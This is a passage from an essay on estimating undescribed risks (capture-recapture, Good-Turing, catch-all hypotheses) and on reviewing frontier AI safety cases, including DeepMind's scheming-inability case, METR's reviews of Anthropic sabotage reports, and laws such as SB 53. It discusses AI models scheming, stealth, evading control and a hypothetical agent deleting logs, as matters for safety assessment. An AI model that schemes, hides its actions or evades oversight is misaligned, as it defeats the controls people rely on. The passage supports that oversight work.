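Ecologists can estimate how many fish a lake holds by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many of the next catch have marks. The same method, capture-recapture, works for hazards if two teams search independently.

Suppose one team lists 20 hazards, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of all hazards. If its 15 are half, there are 30 in total:

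total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two teams have found 25 different hazards between them, which leaves about 5 that neither has found.

This calculation takes little work, and it can suggest that many risks remain unfound. The two groups that examined the London warfarin service found 61 and 72 risks, with about 17 in common. The formula estimates a total of around 258, of which the groups had found 116. If partial matches count as matches, the estimate is still about 157.

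The estimate is usually too low, though, because some hazards are harder for everybody to find. Suppose there are 60 hazards, and each team has an 80 percent chance of finding each of 20 obvious ones but only a 10 percent chance of finding each of the other 40. Each team will list about 20, and about 13 will appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 30, which implies that only 3 or 4 hazards remain unseen, when there are actually about 33.

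The teams in this example find the same things easy even though they never influence each other, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In the extreme case, a hazard that neither team could find appears on neither list, so it has no effect on the estimate. The formula therefore can't count the communication problems that both London groups missed.

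The estimate can also be far too high. If the teams agree to divide the work, with one looking at software and the other at staffing, their lists will hardly overlap. A developer should therefore let both teams search everything, give them different starting materials, and treat the result as a minimum. A large estimate of unseen hazards is good evidence that the list is incomplete, but a small one is only weak evidence that it is complete.

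### Estimating the chance of something new

Counting hazards doesn't show how likely they are. Alan Turing worked on a version of that problem as a wartime codebreaker, and his colleague I. J. Good published the solution in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate uses a simple count:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total number of events

To see why, imagine removing one event at random from the records. If it was the only one of its kind, nobody who read the rest would have been prepared for it. The share of events that were the only one of their kind therefore shows how often events have come as a surprise, and suggests how often they will in future.

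Suppose an AI company recorded 500 incidents last year, and 15 kinds of incident occurred exactly once. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 3 percent. If the company has another 500 incidents this year, about 15 should be of kinds it has never seen, most of them minor. If 1 in 1,000 new kinds of incident is catastrophic, the probability of an undescribed catastrophe is about 1.5 percent a year. The 1 in 1,000 figure is a guess, but it is easier to argue about than a bare statement that unknown risks are small.

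The estimate is much better for common surprises than for rare ones. A kind of failure that makes up 1 in 10,000 incidents has a 95 percent chance of not appearing among 500 incidents. If every kind of incident has occurred at least twice, the formula gives a zero chance that the next incident will be of a new kind, which is not credible.

The estimate also depends on how staff sort the incidents. If they file anything puzzling under "operator error", kinds of incident seen only once disappear from the records and the company looks well prepared. The formula assumes that next year's incidents come from the same source as last year's. A new AI model with new abilities breaks that assumption, so a company should expect more surprises after a major release than the formula predicts from its old records.

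### Why evidence can't update a catch-all

A Bayesian might try to avoid these estimates by adding a hypothesis that the truth is not on the list. The philosopher Abner Shimony called this the catch-all hypothesis in 1970. Evidence can never raise a probability of zero, so the catch-all has to start with some probability. But Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true, and there is no way to derive that from a hypothesis that makes no predictions.

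The effect on the answer can be very large. Suppose the catch-all starts with a probability of 10 percent, and an incident occurs that had a 1 in 1,000 chance under the listed hypotheses.

| Chance of the incident if the catch-all is true | Probability of the catch-all afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 percent |

The evidence doesn't show which row is right. Wesley Salmon thought this difficulty could not be overcome, and in 1990 he recommended comparing described hypotheses only with each other, since the catch-all then cancels out. That is often enough for scientists choosing between two theories, but a regulator needs to know whether the risk is below a limit. She can't work that out from knowing that one listed accident is three times as likely as another.

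A crude solution is for the regulator to agree in advance to treat the catch-all as spreading its probability evenly over, say, 100 broad types of incident. Any incident much less likely than 1 in 100 under the listed hypotheses would then raise the probability of the catch-all. The number 100 is arbitrary, but the rule at least makes surprising incidents count as evidence against the list. AECL would have benefited from such a rule after the Hamilton accident, which its engineers could not reproduce.

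The history of science gives another reason to keep the catch-all well above zero. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported well and that later scientists accepted. He drew heavily on nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin ruled out the rivals he could think of, but modern genetics was not among them. Eliminating every known rival strongly supports a theory only if the true theory is likely to be among those considered.

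Critics reply that modern science has far more people looking for alternatives, and that its mature theories have survived much more testing. This is a fair defence of chemistry, but it helps much less with threat models for AI, which are only a few years old. Experiments in 2025 had already twice produced results those models did not predict. However, Stanford's examples are whole theories, while finding a missing hazard may only require somebody to notice one more component, such as a cable.

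### When somebody describes a new possibility

A catch-all for undescribed failures shrinks when somebody describes one of them. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this step, because it redistributes probability only among possibilities already on the list.

Under reverse Bayesianism, a rule Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013, a person who learns of a new possibility should keep the probabilities of the old ones in the same ratios. Suppose an engineer gives three possible causes of a fault 50, 30 and 20 percent, and a colleague points out a fourth. If the engineer gives the fourth 10 percent, the others become 45, 27 and 18. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new cause should get, which is the number a safety case most needs.

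In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that even the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house after she has said she would be working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair and are not just friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning his surprise birthday party. This makes an affair less likely compared with ordinary friendship, because a party would explain the evidence that had counted against friendship.

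Suppose a team investigating an incident thinks an AI agent deleted some logs deliberately, because the team can't think of an innocent reason. If an engineer then discovers that a cleanup script could have caused the deletion, the team should go back to the evidence and ask again what each explanation predicted, rather than just scale down its old probabilities. A safety case should be reopened in the same way when reviewers find a new pathway, because the discovery may weaken arguments about the old ones.

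### Would a reserve block every decision?

If nobody can prove that an action has no undescribed dangers, and the possible harm is large enough, reserving probability for such dangers seems to forbid every action. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this worry to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets your wallet by promising an enormous reward that you can't quite rule out. It argues that the worry hardly applies to AI, because the proposed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

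Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that this would destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. Probability reserved for undescribed failures should therefore affect a decision only when there is some reason to expect more danger from one option than the other. There usually is such a reason with a powerful new AI system, because it does things that nothing has done before. But refusing to release a system also carries undescribed risks. For example, a hospital that rejects an AI tool for reading scans continues to rely on tired radiologists, and nobody has fully listed the ways they can fail either.

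They also apply their argument to itself. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that a report's figure of 1 in a billion should stand. If their method gives 1 in a million, the weighted average is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The objection is stronger when the limit on risk is very strict, like the 1 in 10 million per year in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. If their argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the risk in that case has to be below 1 in 100,000 per year, and it is hard to see what could justify that number for a highly capable system. I think a developer can't show that a system meets such a limit with an inability argument alone. The developer then needs either a less strict limit or a different kind of support.

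Independent arguments can partly protect a safety case against a flaw in any one of them. The 2008 safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider had three layers. Accepted physics implies that the black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would be dangerous only if they could also shed their electric charge, which accepted physics makes unlikely. If they could do that too, natural collisions would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues thought the combined argument was much stronger than any single layer, but still not enough. They asked for further work on how likely the argument was to be flawed and how great the risk would be if it were, but they did not argue that the collider should never run.

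A developer can also directly reduce the risk given a flaw by limiting the damage an undescribed failure could do before somebody stops it. For example, it might release a system to 1 percent of users for the first two months and keep the ability to withdraw it within an hour. That could greatly reduce the probability reserved for harms that grow with use and show up quickly. It would do very little about a failure that a single copy of the model could cause, or that stays hidden until the release is complete.

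## Why do known gaps stay out of the model, and who has to look for them?

A reserve of probability is meant for failures that nobody has described. But often somebody has already described what the model leaves out, as economists had described credit frictions before 2008, and the problem is getting that knowledge to the people who maintain the model.

### Warnings inside the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and is supposed to warn its member countries about risks. Its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned about complex financial products in 2005, according to SBS's *IMF 'ignored warnings on coming crisis'*. But the Fund's official message stayed optimistic. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office tried to explain why in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011).

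The evaluators did not think a lack of data was a core reason. Staff had figures on credit growth, leverage and household finances but ignored or misread many of them. Most were macroeconomists who shared the view that crises were unlikely in rich countries with sophisticated markets, and they tended not to question it. They also hesitated to challenge the authorities in those countries, who had better access to banking data and many well-qualified economists of their own.

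Departments shared little with each other. The Fund's twice-yearly report on global financial stability identified some of the risks, but only in general terms. Almost half of the survey respondents in the departments that dealt with individual countries said they seldom or never used it, mostly because they learned little from it about the country they worked on. Departments also commented on each other's drafts so late that the authors had usually already made up their minds.

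Staff had good reasons to keep quiet. Several senior people told the evaluators that strongly contrarian views could "ruin one's career", while nobody was penalized for a conventional assessment that turned out to be wrong. The evaluators found no overt pressure from the United States to change the message, and they thought self-censorship mattered more than political interference.

In Iceland, a correct warning achieved little. The country's banking sector grew from about 100 percent of national output in 2003 to almost 1,000 percent. At a 2007 meeting, an IMF board member said Iceland was essentially functioning like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. IMF staff called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable" in their report for that year, and the Fund then left Iceland without a mission chief for about six months.

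The evaluators had the benefit of hindsight, and they admit that their ranking of the causes is subjective. An institution also can't act on every warning it receives. The IMF had warned for years about a disorderly fall in the dollar, which was not how the crisis began. But someone could at least have checked the claim about Iceland's banks against figures the IMF already had.

### When everyone does their own job properly

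In November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed that the credit crunch was coming. The British Academy held a forum on her question, and Besley and Hennessy (2009) summarised the answers in a letter to her, *The Global Financial Crisis*. They wrote that many people had foreseen a crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing and ferocity.

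One major bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers. Most risk calculations covered one part of financial activity, and the people doing them often did them well. The danger lay in the connections between the parts, over which no single authority had jurisdiction. Besley and Hennessy concluded that the failure was mainly one "of the collective imagination of many bright people".

That conclusion doesn't fit the rest of the letter very well, since people had imagined much of it. The lack of jurisdiction seems a better explanation. In a second letter, Besley and Hennessy quote a more specific account of the British authorities. The financial regulator concentrated on how firms treated their customers, the Bank of England concentrated on monetary policy and cut back its work on financial stability, and the Treasury failed to put the pieces together.

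An AI company can easily divide its work in the same way. Suppose one team tests for help with biological weapons, a second for cyberattacks and a third for scheming, and each correctly reports a low risk. Neither the second team nor the third tests for a person who uses a scheming model to attack a power grid. Hiring more people for either team won't help much unless somebody's job includes testing for combinations of these risks.

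### Why a wrong model can survive a better rival

An organisation may never drop a wrong model, even if it keeps comparing it with better ones. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) proves that this can happen even with unlimited data and a rival model that is exactly right. A later version, *Robust Misspecified Models*, appeared in the American Economic Review (2026).

The decision-maker in Ba's theory repeatedly chooses an action and observes the outcome. She acts on her current model but also keeps a score for a rival:

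score = P(outcomes so far | rival) / P(outcomes so far | current model)

If the score passes a threshold, say 10, she switches to the rival.

Suppose a savings account pays exactly 2 percent a year, and shares return 6 percent on average. A pessimistic investor believes that shares return nothing on average, so she keeps her money in the account and earns 2 percent. Her model and the true model both predict that return, so the score stays at 1 forever and she never switches.

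An optimist who believes that shares return 12 percent will buy them and see what they actually return. If yearly returns typically vary by about 10 percentage points around their average, the score of the true model will pass 10 after roughly 13 years. Ba finds the same asymmetry in a fuller model with several risky assets, where extreme pessimism can survive against any rival but extreme optimism can't. Mild mistakes in either direction can also survive, because the investor can explain them away as peculiarities of particular assets.

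A decision-maker can keep a wrong model against every competing model if and only if the wrong model has what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, and she has some chance of settling into it permanently. In such an equilibrium, her actions are the best ones according to her model, and their outcomes match its predictions exactly. She must also start out fairly sure of the beliefs that support those actions. Otherwise, at least one competing model would replace hers.

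Ba assumes that every model gives some probability to every outcome that can happen, so this trap is different from giving a failure zero probability. The pessimist could learn the truth from the right data, but her own actions never produce those data. Ba's investor sees only her own returns, though a real investor could look up share prices in a newspaper.

Considering more rivals is only a partial solution, because with enough of them, one will probably fit the early data better by luck, and the decision-maker may abandon even a true model. Ba shows that raising the threshold for switching above the number of rivals prevents this. Someone who compares her model with 20 others should therefore want odds of more than 20 to 1 before switching.

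After the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, the IMF began a regular exercise to find vulnerable economies, but left out advanced economies because it thought they were safe. Board members and others asked the IMF to include them, without success. The exercise therefore could not produce evidence that advanced economies were at risk. In 2009, IMF staff built a version for advanced economies and ran it on data from 2006. The results put the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland at high risk of a crisis in 2007. Staff designed this version after the crisis, so one built in 2006 might not have done so well.

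An AI developer can make the same mistake. Suppose its threat model assumes that severe harm requires stealth, so the developer spends its whole monitoring budget looking for stealth and finds none. A rival threat model, in which ordinary mistakes can also cause severe harm, predicts the same result, so the result doesn't favour either model.

To learn which is right, the developer has to run a test on which the two threat models predict different results. For example, engineers could re-examine 200 randomly chosen code changes that an AI wrote and reviewers approved. Suppose the developer's threat model implies a serious defect in 1 change in 1,000, and the rival implies 1 in 50. If the engineers find four defects, the evidence favours the rival by about 3,700 to 1. If they find none, it favours the developer's threat model by about 47 to 1.

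### Should developers write their own safety cases?

A developer that writes its own safety case has a commercial interest in the conclusion and is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits one's expectations and overlook evidence that doesn't. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives both as reasons for outside review.

The evidence on how much confirmation bias distorts safety cases comes mainly from case histories. Many of the people who worked on the Nimrod safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and the IMF's evaluators thought the bias might explain why staff fixated on the dollar and overlooked other risks. These examples show that confirmation bias can do serious damage, but not how common it is.

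DeepMind also has a conflict of interest. Its safety case depends on the model lacking situational awareness and stealth. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness makes an AI agent more useful, and that stealth draws on creativity and planning, which customers also want. Other people at the company are therefore working to improve these abilities while the safety case is in force. The reviewers want such a case to state in advance which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

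Even so, Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers continue to write the safety case themselves, so that they take responsibility for it. This seems right, because the developer's staff know the system best and are the only people who can change it. If a consultant wrote the case, the company could treat it as paperwork and never learn what was in it.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* would put more of the burden on the decision-maker. That person would record how they framed the decision and why, what they don't understand and whether it matters, and anything that makes them uneasy. They would then have to show that they can explain the safety case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The team has devised tests of these abilities but has not yet given them to anyone.

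The note about unease could be the most useful part, because people often sense a gap before they can describe it. An engineer worried about weekend staffing could record that concern without first working out exactly how it could lead to an accident. But if managers hold these notes against the people who write them, staff will soon report no concerns, as the IMF's experience suggests.

### How outsiders reviewed DeepMind's case

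Six people carried out the 2026 review, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Some of them had not worked on safety cases before. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

After some background reading, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that the first person to speak wouldn't set the agenda. The group then examined the case's scope and logic and drew up its own model of the system, since DeepMind had not published one. It brainstormed ways an AI used inside the company could cause severe harm and worked out four of them in detail. Smaller teams searched for counterexamples, checked the cited literature and judged how strongly each test result supported the claims.

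The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they took from Nancy Leveson. They wrote three counter-cases. In the first, they argued that the tests could not establish that the model lacked dangerous abilities. In the second, they argued that human oversight of AI is weaker than DeepMind's comparison with employees implied, for example because an AI can produce more work than people can check. In the third, they argued that tests of a finished product are not enough without evidence about how the company builds and manages its systems.

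The doubts that reviewers noted in their first solo reading, taken together, already included many of the points they later developed, and the more experienced reviewers found more of these points. A company with only a week to spare could therefore learn a lot by asking several experienced outsiders to read a case separately and then pooling their notes. The reviewers never properly followed up a few of their early doubts, including the objection that the case treats scheming ability as something a model either has or lacks. Two reviewers later used a formal method to weigh the evidence, and they said that the exercise sharpened their thinking but that its outputs were not directly useful.

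The reviewers spent a good deal of their time dealing with missing information. The published case did not say which teams would use the AI, what tools it would have or how people would oversee it. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. They also had no log of hazards, no target for reducing risk and no estimate of the risk that remained. They say closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for these documents before doing any more work.

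### What METR could see

The table compares the DeepMind review with METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, as METR (2025) describes it.

| | Review of DeepMind's case | METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Published material only | The unredacted report, and a draft internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team |
| Contact with the developer | A clarification at the start, and comments on a draft | Written answers and interviews with key employees |
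| Ways harm could happen | Reviewers drafted their own | METR assessed the list in Anthropic's report |

METR's 2026 reviews also show what changed as a result. For both the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and the February report on automated research, METR (2026) published one review of the original and another of a revised version, with an appendix on the differences between the two. Anthropic's authors could still change their minds when the comments arrived, unlike many IMF authors.

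Access is most useful for checking claims that a developer has already made, but it is less clear that it helps reviewers find claims that are missing. The reviewers of DeepMind's case identified the possibility of severe harm without stealth by reading about CrowdStrike, which required no access. However, reviewers without access can't find a gap that depends on the details of a company's staffing or permissions.

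Access might also make reviewers more deferential. IMF staff deferred to national authorities partly because those authorities had better data, and METR also depends on companies for access. There is little sign of this so far, since METR's reviews contain plenty of criticism. In its 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR reports that it had more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations of this kind.

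Reviewers would do well to draft their own list of dangers before they see the developer's, as Barrett and colleagues recommend, and then get full access. Reading the developer's list first makes it harder to think of dangers it leaves out.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to "identifying the systemic risks stemming from the model". They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

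The Code also requires them to compile a list of other possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking into account incidents and near misses. Their tests must include open-ended ones that look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". These requirements create a duty to search for unlisted risks, but they don't require anyone to test whether the company's framework could represent a failure it had missed, for example by planting one.

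California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or an AI evading control. A faulty update like CrowdStrike's, written by an AI and approved by a person in good faith, would fall outside the definition however much damage it did.

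A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 by assessing listed risks, and has no duty to ask what the list leaves out. It must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but need not let them choose the questions. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow SB 53 closely, has much the same limitation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 does more about discouraged dissent. It bars retaliation against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. These measures would have suited the IMF economists who feared for their careers. But the protection covers only dangers from catastrophic risks, as the law defines them, and breaches of the law itself. An employee worried about another kind of danger would have to rely on more general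 laws.

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, three major proposals on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could look beyond a company's own list if their instructions allowed it.

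Company policies mostly start from a list too. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria are reasonable for deciding what to test first, but they exclude harms that nobody can measure yet. OpenAI keeps separate research categories for studying some of the risks that don't qualify.

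Anthropic's August 2026 report goes further and explicitly claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest, can request an external review of the report but had not done so when the report was published, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Next time, the trust could ask reviewers to list the dangers they see before they read Anthropic's list.
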